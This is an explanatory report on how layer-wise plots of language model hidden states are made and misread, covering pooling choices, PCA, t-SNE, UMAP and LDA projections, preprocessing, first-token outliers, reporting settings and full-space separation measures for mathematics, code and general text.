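# Layer-wise plots of language model representations: what early, middle and late layers show about mathematics, code and general text

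## What is being plotted when a layer of a language model is drawn as points?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. To do so, it converts the text into vectors (long lists of numbers) and changes them in a series of steps called layers. A layer-wise plot shows the vectors at one of these layers. The researcher runs a few hundred texts through the model, saves one vector per text at the chosen layer, reduces the vectors to two dimensions and draws each text as a point. Repeating this at several layers gives a row of scatter plots. Researchers often colour the points by domain, such as mathematics, code and general text, to see whether the colours form separate patches and whether the patches change from layer to layer.

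These plots are easy to make and to over-interpret. Much of what they show depends on choices the researcher makes before plotting, starting with which of the model's many vectors represents each text.

### From a prompt to a table of numbers

Given the prompt "The derivative of x squared is", a language model's software first splits the text into tokens. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines a token as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Less common words tend to be split into several tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which one model received as "Libert" and "arian". Each token has an integer ID, which identifies one row of a large table that the model learned in training. That row is a vector called the token's embedding. At this stage the vector depends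 only on the token, so "is" has the same embedding in a calculus exercise as in a letter.

The embeddings then go through the layers. In a transformer, the standard design for large language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network known as an MLP then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on:

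$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, $a$ is the update from attention and $m$ is the update from the MLP. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) describes this running sum as the residual stream, a channel that all the model's components share. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. For the example prompt, "2" should get a high score.

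Attention in these models lets the hidden state at position $t$ draw on positions 1 to $t$ but not on later ones. This is why Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the terms left-to-right and causal language modelling in *Speech and Language Processing*.

Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the documentation for a widely used software library, lists one set of hidden states for the embeddings plus one for each layer. That makes 33 vectors for every token position, with the embedding as layer 0, so a text of 200 tokens yields 6,600 vectors. If one vector per layer is kept for each of 300 texts, each layer becomes a table of 300 rows and 4,096 columns, about 1.2 million numbers. The plot reduces each layer's table to two coordinates per text, or 600 numbers.

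Papers number layers differently. Ning and colleagues count from zero, so their "block 0" produces what others call layer 1. Hugging Face also warns that the last entry in the list of hidden states does not always match the model's final hidden state, because some models normalise that state before returning it. An abrupt change in the last plot of a series may only reflect this rescaling.

### One vector for a whole text

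A text has as many hidden states per layer as it has tokens, and a plot needs one. There are two common solutions. The researcher can take the last-token state, which is the hidden state of the final token, or use mean pooling, which averages the hidden states of all $T$ tokens:

$$h_{\text{last}}^{(\ell)} = h_T^{(\ell)} \qquad\qquad h_{\text{mean}}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{(\ell)}$$

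The argument for the last token follows from one-way attention. As *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out, only the final position has access to the whole input, whereas an average mixes in states that each rest on a fragment of it. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, tested how well a model's vectors for image captions matched the similarities between the images themselves. Averaging over the tokens of the prompt did no better than taking a single good token near its end. (Averaging over text that the model itself generated did help, but a plot of existing documents contains no such text.)

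The model uses the last-token state to predict the next token, and the state reflects a text's closing words more than the rest. *Causal2Vec* (2025) describes this as a recency bias that can distort the vectors of long texts. Wolfram and Schein (2025) give an example in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. Among 2,048 web texts, they found the ten whose last-token states at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B were closest to that of a text about ice climbing. These included a piece about Donald Trump and a quiz on a baking show, and many of the ten ended with some version of "Follow _ on Twitter". At layer 30, the ten closest texts were entirely different. A plot of layer 10 could therefore show texts with a common sign-off as a cluster, whatever their subject.

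Mean pooling gives every token equal weight, so it favours overall vocabulary. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes (simple classifiers that draw one flat boundary through the space of hidden states) to detect whether a short passage expressed ambition. With averaged embeddings from layer 0, before any attention, the probe was right 87% of the time. A simple word count does much the same thing. The average failed in longer stories where only two of 32 sentences expressed ambition, because the other thirty diluted the signal. Dilution matters less for domain plots, since a page of code is code throughout.

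When a text is plotted as the average of its tokens' hidden states, its length can affect where the point falls. Ning and colleagues found that in the intermediate layers of LLaMA, the first token's hidden state is far larger than the rest. In an average over $T$ tokens, that state has a weight of $1/T$, so it affects the average more in short texts than in long ones. If the chat messages in a dataset are shorter than the code files, this alone could separate the two groups in the plot.

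In direct comparisons, averaging over tokens does better than taking the last token, but often only slightly. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 pooling rules on three models and 17 concepts, scoring each by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a text with the concept above a text without it. The last-token rule averaged 0.764, and the best rule, which works on windows of tokens, averaged 0.780. The last-token rule was also less stable from model to model. For sentiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports no significant difference between the last token and the mean. The gap was much wider in one test in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), where replacing the mean with the last token lowered accuracy at finding the step where an AI agent made its mistake from 39% to 29%.

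Averaged vectors and last-token states both seem to reflect a mix of wording and meaning. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) built triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase, and a decoy that shared most of the sentence's words but changed its meaning. At every layer, they checked whether the paraphrase lay closer to the sentence than the decoy did. Averaged vectors generally passed this test more often than last-token states, but shared wording caused errors in both at every depth.

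Code and prose differ enough that they can probably be told apart whichever pooling rule is used. One of Agarwal's concepts was code documentation, and every pooling rule scored above 0.90 on it. The pooling rule does affect which properties of the texts separate the two groups, and at the very first layers it can determine whether they separate at all.

### When every text ends in the same token

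Many experiments use prompts with identical endings. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), every prompt is a sum that ends with an equals sign and a space, and the probes use the hidden state of that space at each of 32 layers. Prompts for chat models also share an ending, since they usually close with the marker that opens the model's turn.

Suppose, then, that all 300 texts end in the same token $c$, with embedding $e_c$. In a LLaMA-type model the last-token state at layer 0 is simply

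$$h_T^{(0)} = e_c$$

for every text. The 300 rows of the table are identical and the 300 points are one point. Mathematics cannot separate from code here, in the full space or in an honest plot, and any scatter in the picture comes from the plotting method. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, adds a learned vector $p_T$ for the token's position, so its layer-0 state is $e_c + p_T$. Texts can then differ, but only through their length. LLaMA has no such term because it handles position inside attention, by rotating the vectors that attention compares.

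Things change at layer 1. Leaving out normalisation and writing down a single attention head, the update at the final position is

$$a_T^{(1)} = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_j \, W e_{x_j}$$

where $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, $W$ is a learned matrix and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to one. Every earlier word can now contribute. What it contributes, though, is its embedding, which carries no context yet. The last-token state after one layer is therefore built from something like a weighted word count, and it can separate code from prose without the model having worked out much about either.

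Measurements by Abdelwahab and colleagues fit this account. Their probes on the last-token state of Llama-3-8B were close to chance at the embedding layer, as the researchers had expected. The ambition probe reached 81% at layer 1 and 91% at layer 15. *How Much is Left?* (2026) also uses layer 0 as a check. Its probe, which predicted how many tokens a model still had to write, did poorly on the embeddings, so the information could not have come from the current token alone.

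A last-token plot is more misleading when the final token differs by domain. If the code samples all end in a closing bracket and the articles in a full stop, the plot of layer 0 will show two perfectly separated groups because of punctuation alone. Mean-pooled vectors differ at layer 0 wherever the words differ, so a plot of them can also show the domains apart from the start. Two papers may therefore reach different conclusions about whether domains separate "early" only because their samples end differently or because one plots last-token vectors and the other plots averages.

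### What the colours stand for

In this report, a domain is a group of texts defined by source or subject: mathematics, code or general text. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, quote a common definition from Koehn and Knowles, which treats a domain as a corpus from one source that may differ from others in topic, genre, style or formality. The term is loose, because a text's source and subject can suggest different domains. For example, the line "Viruses and virus-like organisms" comes from a European Union legal corpus, but its subject is biology.

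*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) separates two of these meanings by labelling web pages once for topic and once for format, with 24 categories each. The two sets of labels were nearly independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete overlap). The exceptions are a problem for domain plots because they include pairs such as documentation and software development. Mathematics has no topic of its own and falls under "Science & Technology". A plot that takes each domain from a single dataset has none of this independence, because each subject comes in its own dataset's format.

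PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, the usual projection methods, normally place the points using only the table of numbers, and the researcher colours them by label afterwards. Aharoni and Goldberg coloured their plot of sentences from five domains this way. Patches of a single colour are therefore not an artefact of the labels, which is a point in favour of these plots. But the colours show only the distinction the researcher chose, and the same points might look just as orderly if coloured by text length or final token.

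### Early, middle and late

Thirty-three plots are too many for a page, so papers tend to show an early, a middle and a late layer. This choice has some theoretical basis. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and used the resulting damage to propose that models work in four stages. The earliest layers join word pieces into units, the next ones build up features of the text, later ones turn these into candidate predictions, and the last ones sharpen the result. Lad and colleagues add that the boundaries are fuzzy and stages can overlap.

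A late layer is thus not just a more finished version of a middle one. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) scored every layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, and some intermediate layer nearly always beat the last. The paper suggests that the last layer can become too specialised for the training objective. However, Rizwan and colleagues found a dip in several kinds of task about 40 to 60% of the way through. A single plot of "the middle" could fall inside such a dip or miss it.

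A layer's number means little without the model's total number of layers. GPT-2 models have from 12 to 48 layers, so layer 12 is the end of the smallest model and a quarter of the way through the largest. Layers are therefore usually compared by relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the number of layers, with early, middle and late each covering roughly a third. Abdelwahab and colleagues report results at layer 15 for several models, which is a relative depth of 0.47 in Llama-3-8B and 0.63 in the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B.

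Relative depth is only a rough way to compare layers across models. Across 24 models, Wolfram and Schein found that layers at corresponding depths tend to give texts similar neighbours. Yet in the ice-climbing example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B (depth 0.31) agreed on seven of ten neighbours with layer 20 of Google's 42-layer Gemma-2-9B (depth 0.48). The progression is shared, but parts of it take up a larger fraction of the layers in some models. The division into thirds is also a convention. Ning and colleagues counted 22 of LLaMA's 32 blocks as "intermediate" and called their boundaries somewhat arbitrary.

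### Four claims that one picture can suggest

The most modest reading of three cleanly separated patches of colour is that the groups differ, meaning that the vectors from the three datasets occupy different regions at that layer. Measuring the vectors in all 4,096 dimensions can confirm or refute this.

A stronger claim is that **the groups differ in subject matter**. This claim is supported only if the groups stay separate when the texts match in format, length and ending. Otherwise the layer may be grouping the texts by something else, which happens easily, as the Twitter sign-offs show.

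A stronger claim is that **the model learned the difference**. Separation alone is poor evidence for this, because even a network with random weights would give different averages to texts with different words. The claim needs a baseline that shows how much of the difference was already in the input. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model identified prompts associated with derailed responses with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87. The same kind of probe still reached 0.72 on a small model that had never produced such responses, so a good part of the signal came from the prompts.

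The strongest claim is that the model uses the difference when it produces its output. A probe or a plot can show that information is present in the hidden states, but that information may not affect the output. Testing whether it does requires an intervention such as steering, in which the researcher adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. Agarwal ran this kind of test on the concepts in *PoolBench* and found that directions that separated texts well often had little effect on what the model wrote.

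## How do PCA, t-SNE and UMAP reduce thousands of dimensions to two?

Each layer of a model gives a table with one row per text and thousands of columns. A projection replaces each row with two numbers, which always loses some information. Van der Maaten and Hinton note in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008) that eleven points in ten dimensions can all be the same distance from one another. On a flat page, at most three points can, so a projection has to preserve some distances at the expense of others. PCA preserves the broad spread of the points, while t-SNE and UMAP mainly keep each text close to the texts most like it.

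### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest of these methods and the easiest to interpret. Suppose the table has $n$ rows, one per text. The first step is to centre it by subtracting each column's average from that column, which places the cloud of points around the origin. PCA then finds the direction in which the cloud is widest. A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1, and the position of text $i$ along it is the dot product $x_i \cdot v$. The first principal direction is the one with the greatest variance:

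$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i \cdot v)^2$$

The second direction, $v_2$, has the greatest variance among all directions at right angles to the first. Each text then goes on the plot at $(x_i \cdot v_1,\; x_i \cdot v_2)$.

If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th direction, the share of the total variance that the plot shows is

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3 + \dots}$$

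Careful researchers print this share of the variance on the axes, and it is often low. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which plots text vectors of 1,536 numbers, two components typically carried 10 to 15% of the variance for short outputs and could reach about 25% for longer ones. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, add that the percentage measures only how much of the geometry the plot shows, not how far apart the groups are.

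For example, suppose half the texts are code and half are prose, and they differ only along one direction. If code is at +1 and prose is at −1, the variance along that direction is 1. If the texts also vary along two other directions, with a variance of 4 in each, for reasons unrelated to domain, PCA will plot those two because their variance is larger. Code and prose then overlap completely in the plot, even though their positions along the omitted direction would tell them apart.

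PCA has few settings. Each axis is a fixed weighted sum of the original columns, so a researcher can fit the axes on one set of texts and place new texts on them later. The sign of an axis is arbitrary because the data have the same variance along $-v_1$ as along $v_1$, so a plot and its mirror image are equally valid.

Ning and colleagues left out centring to keep the origin in place. Without centring, the first direction maximises the average squared distance from the origin instead of the variance. If all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, the first axis will mostly point towards their average and show little about how they differ.

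### t-SNE

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) converts the distances between the original representations into probabilities of being neighbours. It does the same for the points on the plot, and moves those points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

For text $i$, the probability of choosing text $j$ as a neighbour falls off with distance along a bell curve centred on $i$:

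$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ sets how quickly the probability drops with distance. For example, if a text has only two possible neighbours, at squared distances 1 and 4, and $2\sigma_i^2 = 1$, the numerators are $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ and $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$. Dividing each by their sum, 0.386, gives probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05, so the neighbour that is twice as far away gets about a twentieth of the probability.

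Only the difference between the squared distances matters here, so squared distances of 101 and 104 would give the same 0.95 and 0.05. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that barely separated data can produce a perfectly clustered plot.

The user does not set $\sigma_i$ directly. The setting is the **perplexity**, a smooth count of how many neighbours each text has:

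$$\text{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

In the example the perplexity is about 1.2, meaning the text has little more than one effective neighbour. Widening the bell curve to $2\sigma_i^2 = 4$ changes the probabilities to 0.68 and 0.32 and raises the perplexity to about 1.9. The software searches for the width that gives each text the requested perplexity, so the curve is narrow where texts are dense and wide where they are sparse. As a result, a tight group and a loose group can look about equally compact in the plot. Typical perplexities run from 5 to 50, according to van der Maaten and Hinton. In a plot with 100 texts from each of three domains, a perplexity of 30 is equivalent to nearly a third of the texts in one domain.

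The next step averages the two directions, since $i$ may rank $j$ higher than $j$ ranks $i$:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

This also gives isolated texts some influence. Without it, a text far from all the others would have tiny similarities to them, so its place on the plot would hardly affect the result.

The points on the plot, $y_1, \dots, y_n$, have similarities of their own. These use a curve with heavier tails, the Student t-distribution that gives the method its "t":

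$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

The heavier tails address what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. A plane has too little room for all the points that lie at a moderate distance from a given point in a high-dimensional space, and an earlier version of the method squeezed them together in the middle. If we ignore the sums in the denominators, a pair with a similarity of 0.95 sits about 0.23 apart on the plot under either curve. A pair with a similarity of 0.05 sits 1.7 apart under the bell curve and 4.4 apart under the heavy-tailed curve. The heavier tails therefore move moderately different points much farther apart while barely affecting close pairs. This choice of curve creates much of the white space between clusters in a t-SNE plot.

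The software then moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of similarities:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The t-SNE loss penalises one kind of error much more than the other. Drawing two similar texts far apart makes $q_{ij}$ small where $p_{ij}$ is large, which adds a lot to the loss. Drawing two dissimilar texts close together adds little, because $p_{ij}$ multiplies the whole term and is small for dissimilar texts. The plot is therefore most reliable about which texts are near neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran a variant of the method on 6,000 images of handwritten digits. A classifier that gave each image the label of its nearest neighbour was wrong 5.13% of the time using only the two plot coordinates, and 5.75% of the time using all 784 pixel values.

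Each step of the minimisation works like a set of springs, pulling together pairs that are too far apart for their similarity and pushing apart pairs that are too close. In the early steps, the software multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) explains that this strengthens the attractive forces. Similar texts form tight clumps with empty space around them, so the clumps can move past one another before the layout settles.

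Many layouts cannot be improved by any small movement, so the final layout depends on the starting positions. The original t-SNE method started from random ones. *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE* (2026) tested five t-SNE variants on cell data. Random starts gave recognisable clusters whose relative positions changed from run to run, while starting from PCA coordinates gave the same layout each time. If a plot used a random start, mathematics appearing next to code is not evidence that their representations are similar. A PCA start makes the arrangement repeatable, but not necessarily accurate.

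### UMAP

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) has a mathematical justification in topology, but in practice it builds a graph and then draws it, as McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) describe in *UMAP*.

To build the graph, the software links each text to its $k$ nearest neighbours. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two texts and $\rho_i$ the distance from text $i$ to its nearest neighbour, the link from $i$ to $j$ has the weight

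$$w_{i \to j} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

The software chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights from each text add up to $\log_2 k$, which is about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. Subtracting $\rho_i$ means the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. Even a text far from everything else therefore has one full-strength link, so UMAP tends to place it close to some group.

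The two directions of a link then combine into one weight:

$$w_{ij} = w_{i \to j} + w_{j \to i} - w_{i \to j}\, w_{j \to i}$$

Two weights of 0.5 give a combined weight of 0.75. A pair has a weight of zero if neither point is among the other's nearest neighbours, so the graph does not show whether the two points are moderately or extremely far apart.

To draw the graph, the software usually starts from a spectral layout, a set of coordinates computed from the graph's links. It then repeatedly pulls linked texts together, heavier links more often, and after each pull pushes one of the two texts away from a few others chosen at random. On the plot, two points at distance $d$ have the similarity $\nu_{ij} = 1/(1 + a d^{2b})$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The stated goal is to minimise a cross-entropy:

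$$-\sum_{i<j} \Big[ w_{ij} \log \nu_{ij} + (1 - w_{ij}) \log(1 - \nu_{ij}) \Big]$$

The first term rewards drawing linked texts close together, and the second rewards keeping unlinked texts apart.

*On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) shows that UMAP does not minimise this formula. UMAP chooses the points to push away by random sampling, which makes the repulsion much weaker than the formula implies. The formula gives repulsion between unlinked pairs a weight of 1. With 15 neighbours and five random points per pull, the corrected formula gives about 0.07 for 300 texts and about 0.0002 for 100,000. As a result, UMAP mostly reproduces which texts are neighbours and ignores how strong the links are. When Damrich and Hamprecht inverted the link weights for a dataset of worm cells, the plot was about as good as before. When they gave UMAP points from a ring that was already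 two-dimensional, it shrank the ring's band almost to a line. Narrow, crisp shapes in a UMAP plot may therefore come from the method.

UMAP has two main settings. The number of neighbours sets the scale of structure the plot can show. Small values bring out fine detail but tend to break the data into many pieces, while large values better show the overall shape. When McInnes and colleagues used a small value on points scattered evenly at random in a cube, UMAP produced structure that did not exist. The second setting, minimum distance, controls how tightly points can pack together in the plot. McInnes and colleagues call it "an essentially aesthetic parameter". A compact patch of points representing code may therefore only reflect a low minimum distance.

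They also advise care with fewer than 500 samples, because UMAP's approximations work less well on small datasets. Many plots of hidden states have fewer points than that.

Some researchers use a score to choose the number of neighbours. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent emotion, tested values from 3 to 12 and used the one with the highest trustworthiness, a measure of how well neighbourhoods in the plot match those in the original data. This is better than choosing by eye, but the search ran separately for each layer, so plots of two layers can differ because their settings differ.

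### Linear discriminant analysis

Unlike PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the labels to choose the axes. It looks for directions that push the group averages apart while keeping each group narrow:

$$w^{*} = \arg\max_w \; \frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w}$$

Here $S_B$ measures the scatter of the group averages around the overall average, and $S_W$ measures the scatter of texts around their own group's average. With $C$ groups there are at most $C - 1$ such directions, so three domains give two, which can serve as the axes of a plot.

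A linear discriminant analysis (LDA) plot of the same texts used to fit the projection will show clean groups whether or not the groups are real. With 300 texts and 4,096 columns, there are normally enough directions to separate any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss. Fitting the projection on some texts and plotting others tests whether the groups are real.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, show how to use a projection properly to test whether hidden states differ by reasoning operation. They took passages from models' written reasoning and labelled each with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. They scaled the hidden-state vectors to unit length, then reduced them to 128 dimensions with PCA and to seven with LDA. They fitted the projection on training passages only and applied it unchanged to held-out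 passages. They repeated the procedure with random labels as a control.

They also tried using only PCA and the average of each group. For Qwen3-8B with mean-pooled vectors, the AUROC was 0.938 without LDA and 0.937 with it. The separation was therefore already in the hidden states before LDA.

### Separate or shared axes across layers

When each layer in a layer-wise figure has its own projection, most comparisons between panels are unsafe. In a PCA plot, the horizontal axis is the direction of greatest variance at that layer, and this direction is usually different at layer 8 and layer 24. The sign of each axis is arbitrary, so the mathematics points can move from the left of one panel to the right of the next without any matching change in the model. Plotting software also usually stretches each cloud to fill its panel, so a cloud that has doubled in width may look the same size. In t-SNE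 and UMAP plots, the axes have no meaning even within one panel.

The alternative is to fit one projection to several layers together. Marques and colleagues do this in their toolkit, which follows a single word, such as "current", through texts on physics, economics and geography. They fit one PCA to the word's vectors from the embedding and final layers combined, project both layers onto it and draw both panels with the same axis limits. Any shift between the panels then reflects a change in the vectors along the same two directions. The drawback is that neither layer is shown along the two directions in which its own vectors vary most.

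Pooling creates a problem when some layers have much longer vectors than others. If one layer's vectors are ten times as long, its differences count a hundred times as much, because variance grows with the square of length. The shared axes then describe that layer, and points from the other layers bunch together near the middle. Ning and colleagues found that the late layers dominated when they pooled all layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA without rescaling. The average length of the hidden states rose gradually through the layers, jumped in the last block and fell again after the final normalisation.

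With every vector scaled to unit length, both models showed a clear progression from layer to layer. This shift between layers adds variance, and both axes of a pooled PCA can end up capturing it, so that the plot shows little of the difference between mathematics, code and general text. Subtracting each layer's average before pooling would remove the shift, but it would also hide any real movement of the cloud as a whole, so a caption should mention the subtraction.

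Pooling layers works less well for t-SNE and UMAP. Each text would appear once per layer, and if layers occupy different regions, most of a point's nearest neighbours will come from its own layer, so the plot may show a separate cluster for each layer. An alternative is to project the layers separately and align the plots afterwards. McInnes and colleagues compared UMAP runs this way using Procrustes alignment, which shifts, rotates and evenly rescales one plot to match another as closely as possible. This removes arbitrary rotations, but the rescaling also removes real changes in size. A claim that domains move apart with depth needs a measurement in the full space, such as the silhouette score that Marques and colleagues compute at every layer.

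### Rescaling the vectors before projecting them

Centring subtracts the mean representation from every text's representation. This leaves the distances between texts unchanged, so it doesn't affect t-SNE or UMAP when they use straight-line distance, but it does affect PCA. Other common preprocessing steps change the distances.

Scaling each vector to **unit length** discards its size and keeps its direction. For two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$,

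$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

so distance then depends only on the angle, as it does when a researcher uses cosine distance on the original vectors. Marques and colleagues prefer cosine distance because a hidden state's length also reflects things such as how common the token is and where it stands in the text. The drawback is that any real difference in length between domains disappears.

**Standardising** divides each centred column by its standard deviation, so that every column has the same variance. Without it, a column with a standard deviation of 100 contributes 10,000 times as much variance as a column with a standard deviation of 1. Standardising keeps a few high-variance columns from dominating the plot, but it can magnify columns that contain mostly noise. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) standardises its data before making a UMAP plot of about 780,000 tokens in context from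 13 sources, including code and mathematics exercises. The columns are measurements for individual attention heads, and their scales may differ.

Many researchers also run PCA before t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton first reduced all their data to 30 dimensions to save time and suppress some noise. After centring, 300 texts vary along at most 299 directions, so PCA can reduce 4,096 columns to 299 components without losing information. Reducing them to 30 or 50 discards the directions with the least variance, which may include one that separates the domains. McInnes and colleagues found that PCA destroyed much of the structure in one set of object photographs, and they consider UMAP's ability to work on the full data an advantage.

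The order of these steps matters too. Scaling to unit length and then centring gives a different table from centring and then scaling.

### Very large vectors at the first token

The most extreme vectors in many models occur at the first token of a text. Ning and colleagues studied them using passages from books published before 1919: 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2, and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMA-7B. The oversized first-token state described earlier for LLaMA also appeared in the intermediate layers of GPT-2. (The paper names the first model as GPT-2 Large but counts 12 blocks, the number in the smallest GPT-2, so it is unclear which version they used.)

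LLaMA produces very long vectors at the first position even without the special marker that normally starts its inputs. When researchers fed the model each token in its vocabulary by itself, the vast majority produced such vectors. This is surprising because LLaMA has no position vectors, and so no simple way to recognise the first token. The effect appeared after a few layers and shrank again in the final ones, so it affects the early, middle and late panels of a figure differently.

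In a PCA plot of individual tokens, a few unusually long vectors can determine the first axis and squash all the other points together. For this reason, Ning and colleagues often removed the first token position or scaled every vector to unit length. For UMAP, they used cosine distance, which ignores vector length.

When a plot uses hidden states averaged over each text's tokens, the first token can make the first principal axis largely a measure of text length. If every text starts with the same marker, the first token's hidden state is the same vector $c$ in every text, because the first position can only draw on itself. Averaging gives $c$ more weight in short texts. If $c$ is 100 times as long as a typical hidden state, it adds 2 times that typical length to the average of a 50-token text and 0.5 times to that of a 200-token text. Scaling the averages to unit length does not fix this,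 because $c$ has already changed their direction. The researcher has to drop the first token, or rescale the individual hidden states, before averaging. Plots of last-token states leave the first token out, except for one-token texts.

The most striking pattern in Ning and colleagues' plots was that attention and MLP updates fell in separate regions in the intermediate blocks of both models, a pattern unrelated to the texts' subject matter. They saved these updates before the model added them to the residual stream. Their PCA plots showed averages over many passages, which makes any pattern look tidier, but the separation also appeared in their UMAP plot of 500,000 individual vectors, which used a projection fitted to a different 100,000. A paper that plots domains should therefore state exactly where in the layer it took its vectors.

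Position in the text also had a strong influence. In GPT-2, the averaged hidden states formed a regular curve from the first position to the last in every pairing of the first six principal components. In LLaMA, the early positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud, and the pattern faded in the later components.

### What a reader needs to reproduce a figure

A caption like "t-SNE of layer 16" leaves out most of what determines the plot. *Perturbation Dose Responses*, a recent paper, reports more and includes the exact software calls in its supplement. The table lists the choices it reports for its t-SNE plots.

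| Setting | Value | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Data in one fit | All points in an experiment together | Whether positions are comparable across conditions |
| Reduction beforehand | PCA to 50 dimensions | Which small differences survive |
| Distance | Cosine | Whether vector length counts |
| Perplexity | 30, capped at $(N-1)/4$ for $N$ points | How many neighbours shape each point's position |
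| Starting positions | PCA | How the clusters lie relative to one another |
| Learning rate | Automatic | How far the points move at each step |
| Random seed | 42 | Whether a rerun gives the same picture |

The cap on perplexity takes effect when a plot has fewer than 121 points, so it would matter for a plot of 90 texts, 30 from each of three domains. The paper uses t-SNE only for display and computes most of its measurements on ten principal components.

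Readers of a hidden-state plot also need to know the model, the layer and how the paper numbers it, the number and length of the texts, the pooling rule, and any tokens left out. The pooling rule can introduce label information. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) reports its t-SNE settings, including 1,000 iterations and a learning rate of 200, but it averages hidden states only over tokens where a trained probe detected a conflict. The labels used to train the probe therefore influenced the plotted vectors, even though t-SNE itself did not use those labels.

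For UMAP, the list should include the number of neighbours, the minimum distance, the distance measure and the software version. Even with all of these, a reader may not be able to reproduce a figure exactly. Common versions of UMAP run several calculations in parallel, and *ScaleMAP* (2026) warns that the order in which they finish can change the result even with the same seed, so it uses five runs in its comparisons.

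## When does a plot misstate how far apart the groups are, and what can check it?

A reproducible plot can still misstate how far apart the groups are. t-SNE can show a wide gap between groups that barely differ, and PCA can show two groups overlapping when a simple classifier would tell them apart almost perfectly. Measuring separation on the original vectors, before any projection, avoids these distortions. Four methods are common, and they can give conflicting results on the same data.

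### Four measurements in the full space

The **silhouette score** compares how close a text is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group:

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the average distance from text $i$ to the rest of its own group, and $b_i$ is its average distance to the texts of the nearest other group. A dataset's score is the average over its texts. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. A negative score means texts tend to lie closer to another group than to their own.

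Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, proposed the **generalised discrimination value** (GDV) for comparing the layers of a neural network. The calculation standardises each of the $D$ columns and halves the result. It then takes the average distance within groups and subtracts the average distance between groups:

$$\text{GDV} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar d(C_k) \;-\; \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<m}\bar d(C_k, C_m)\right]$$

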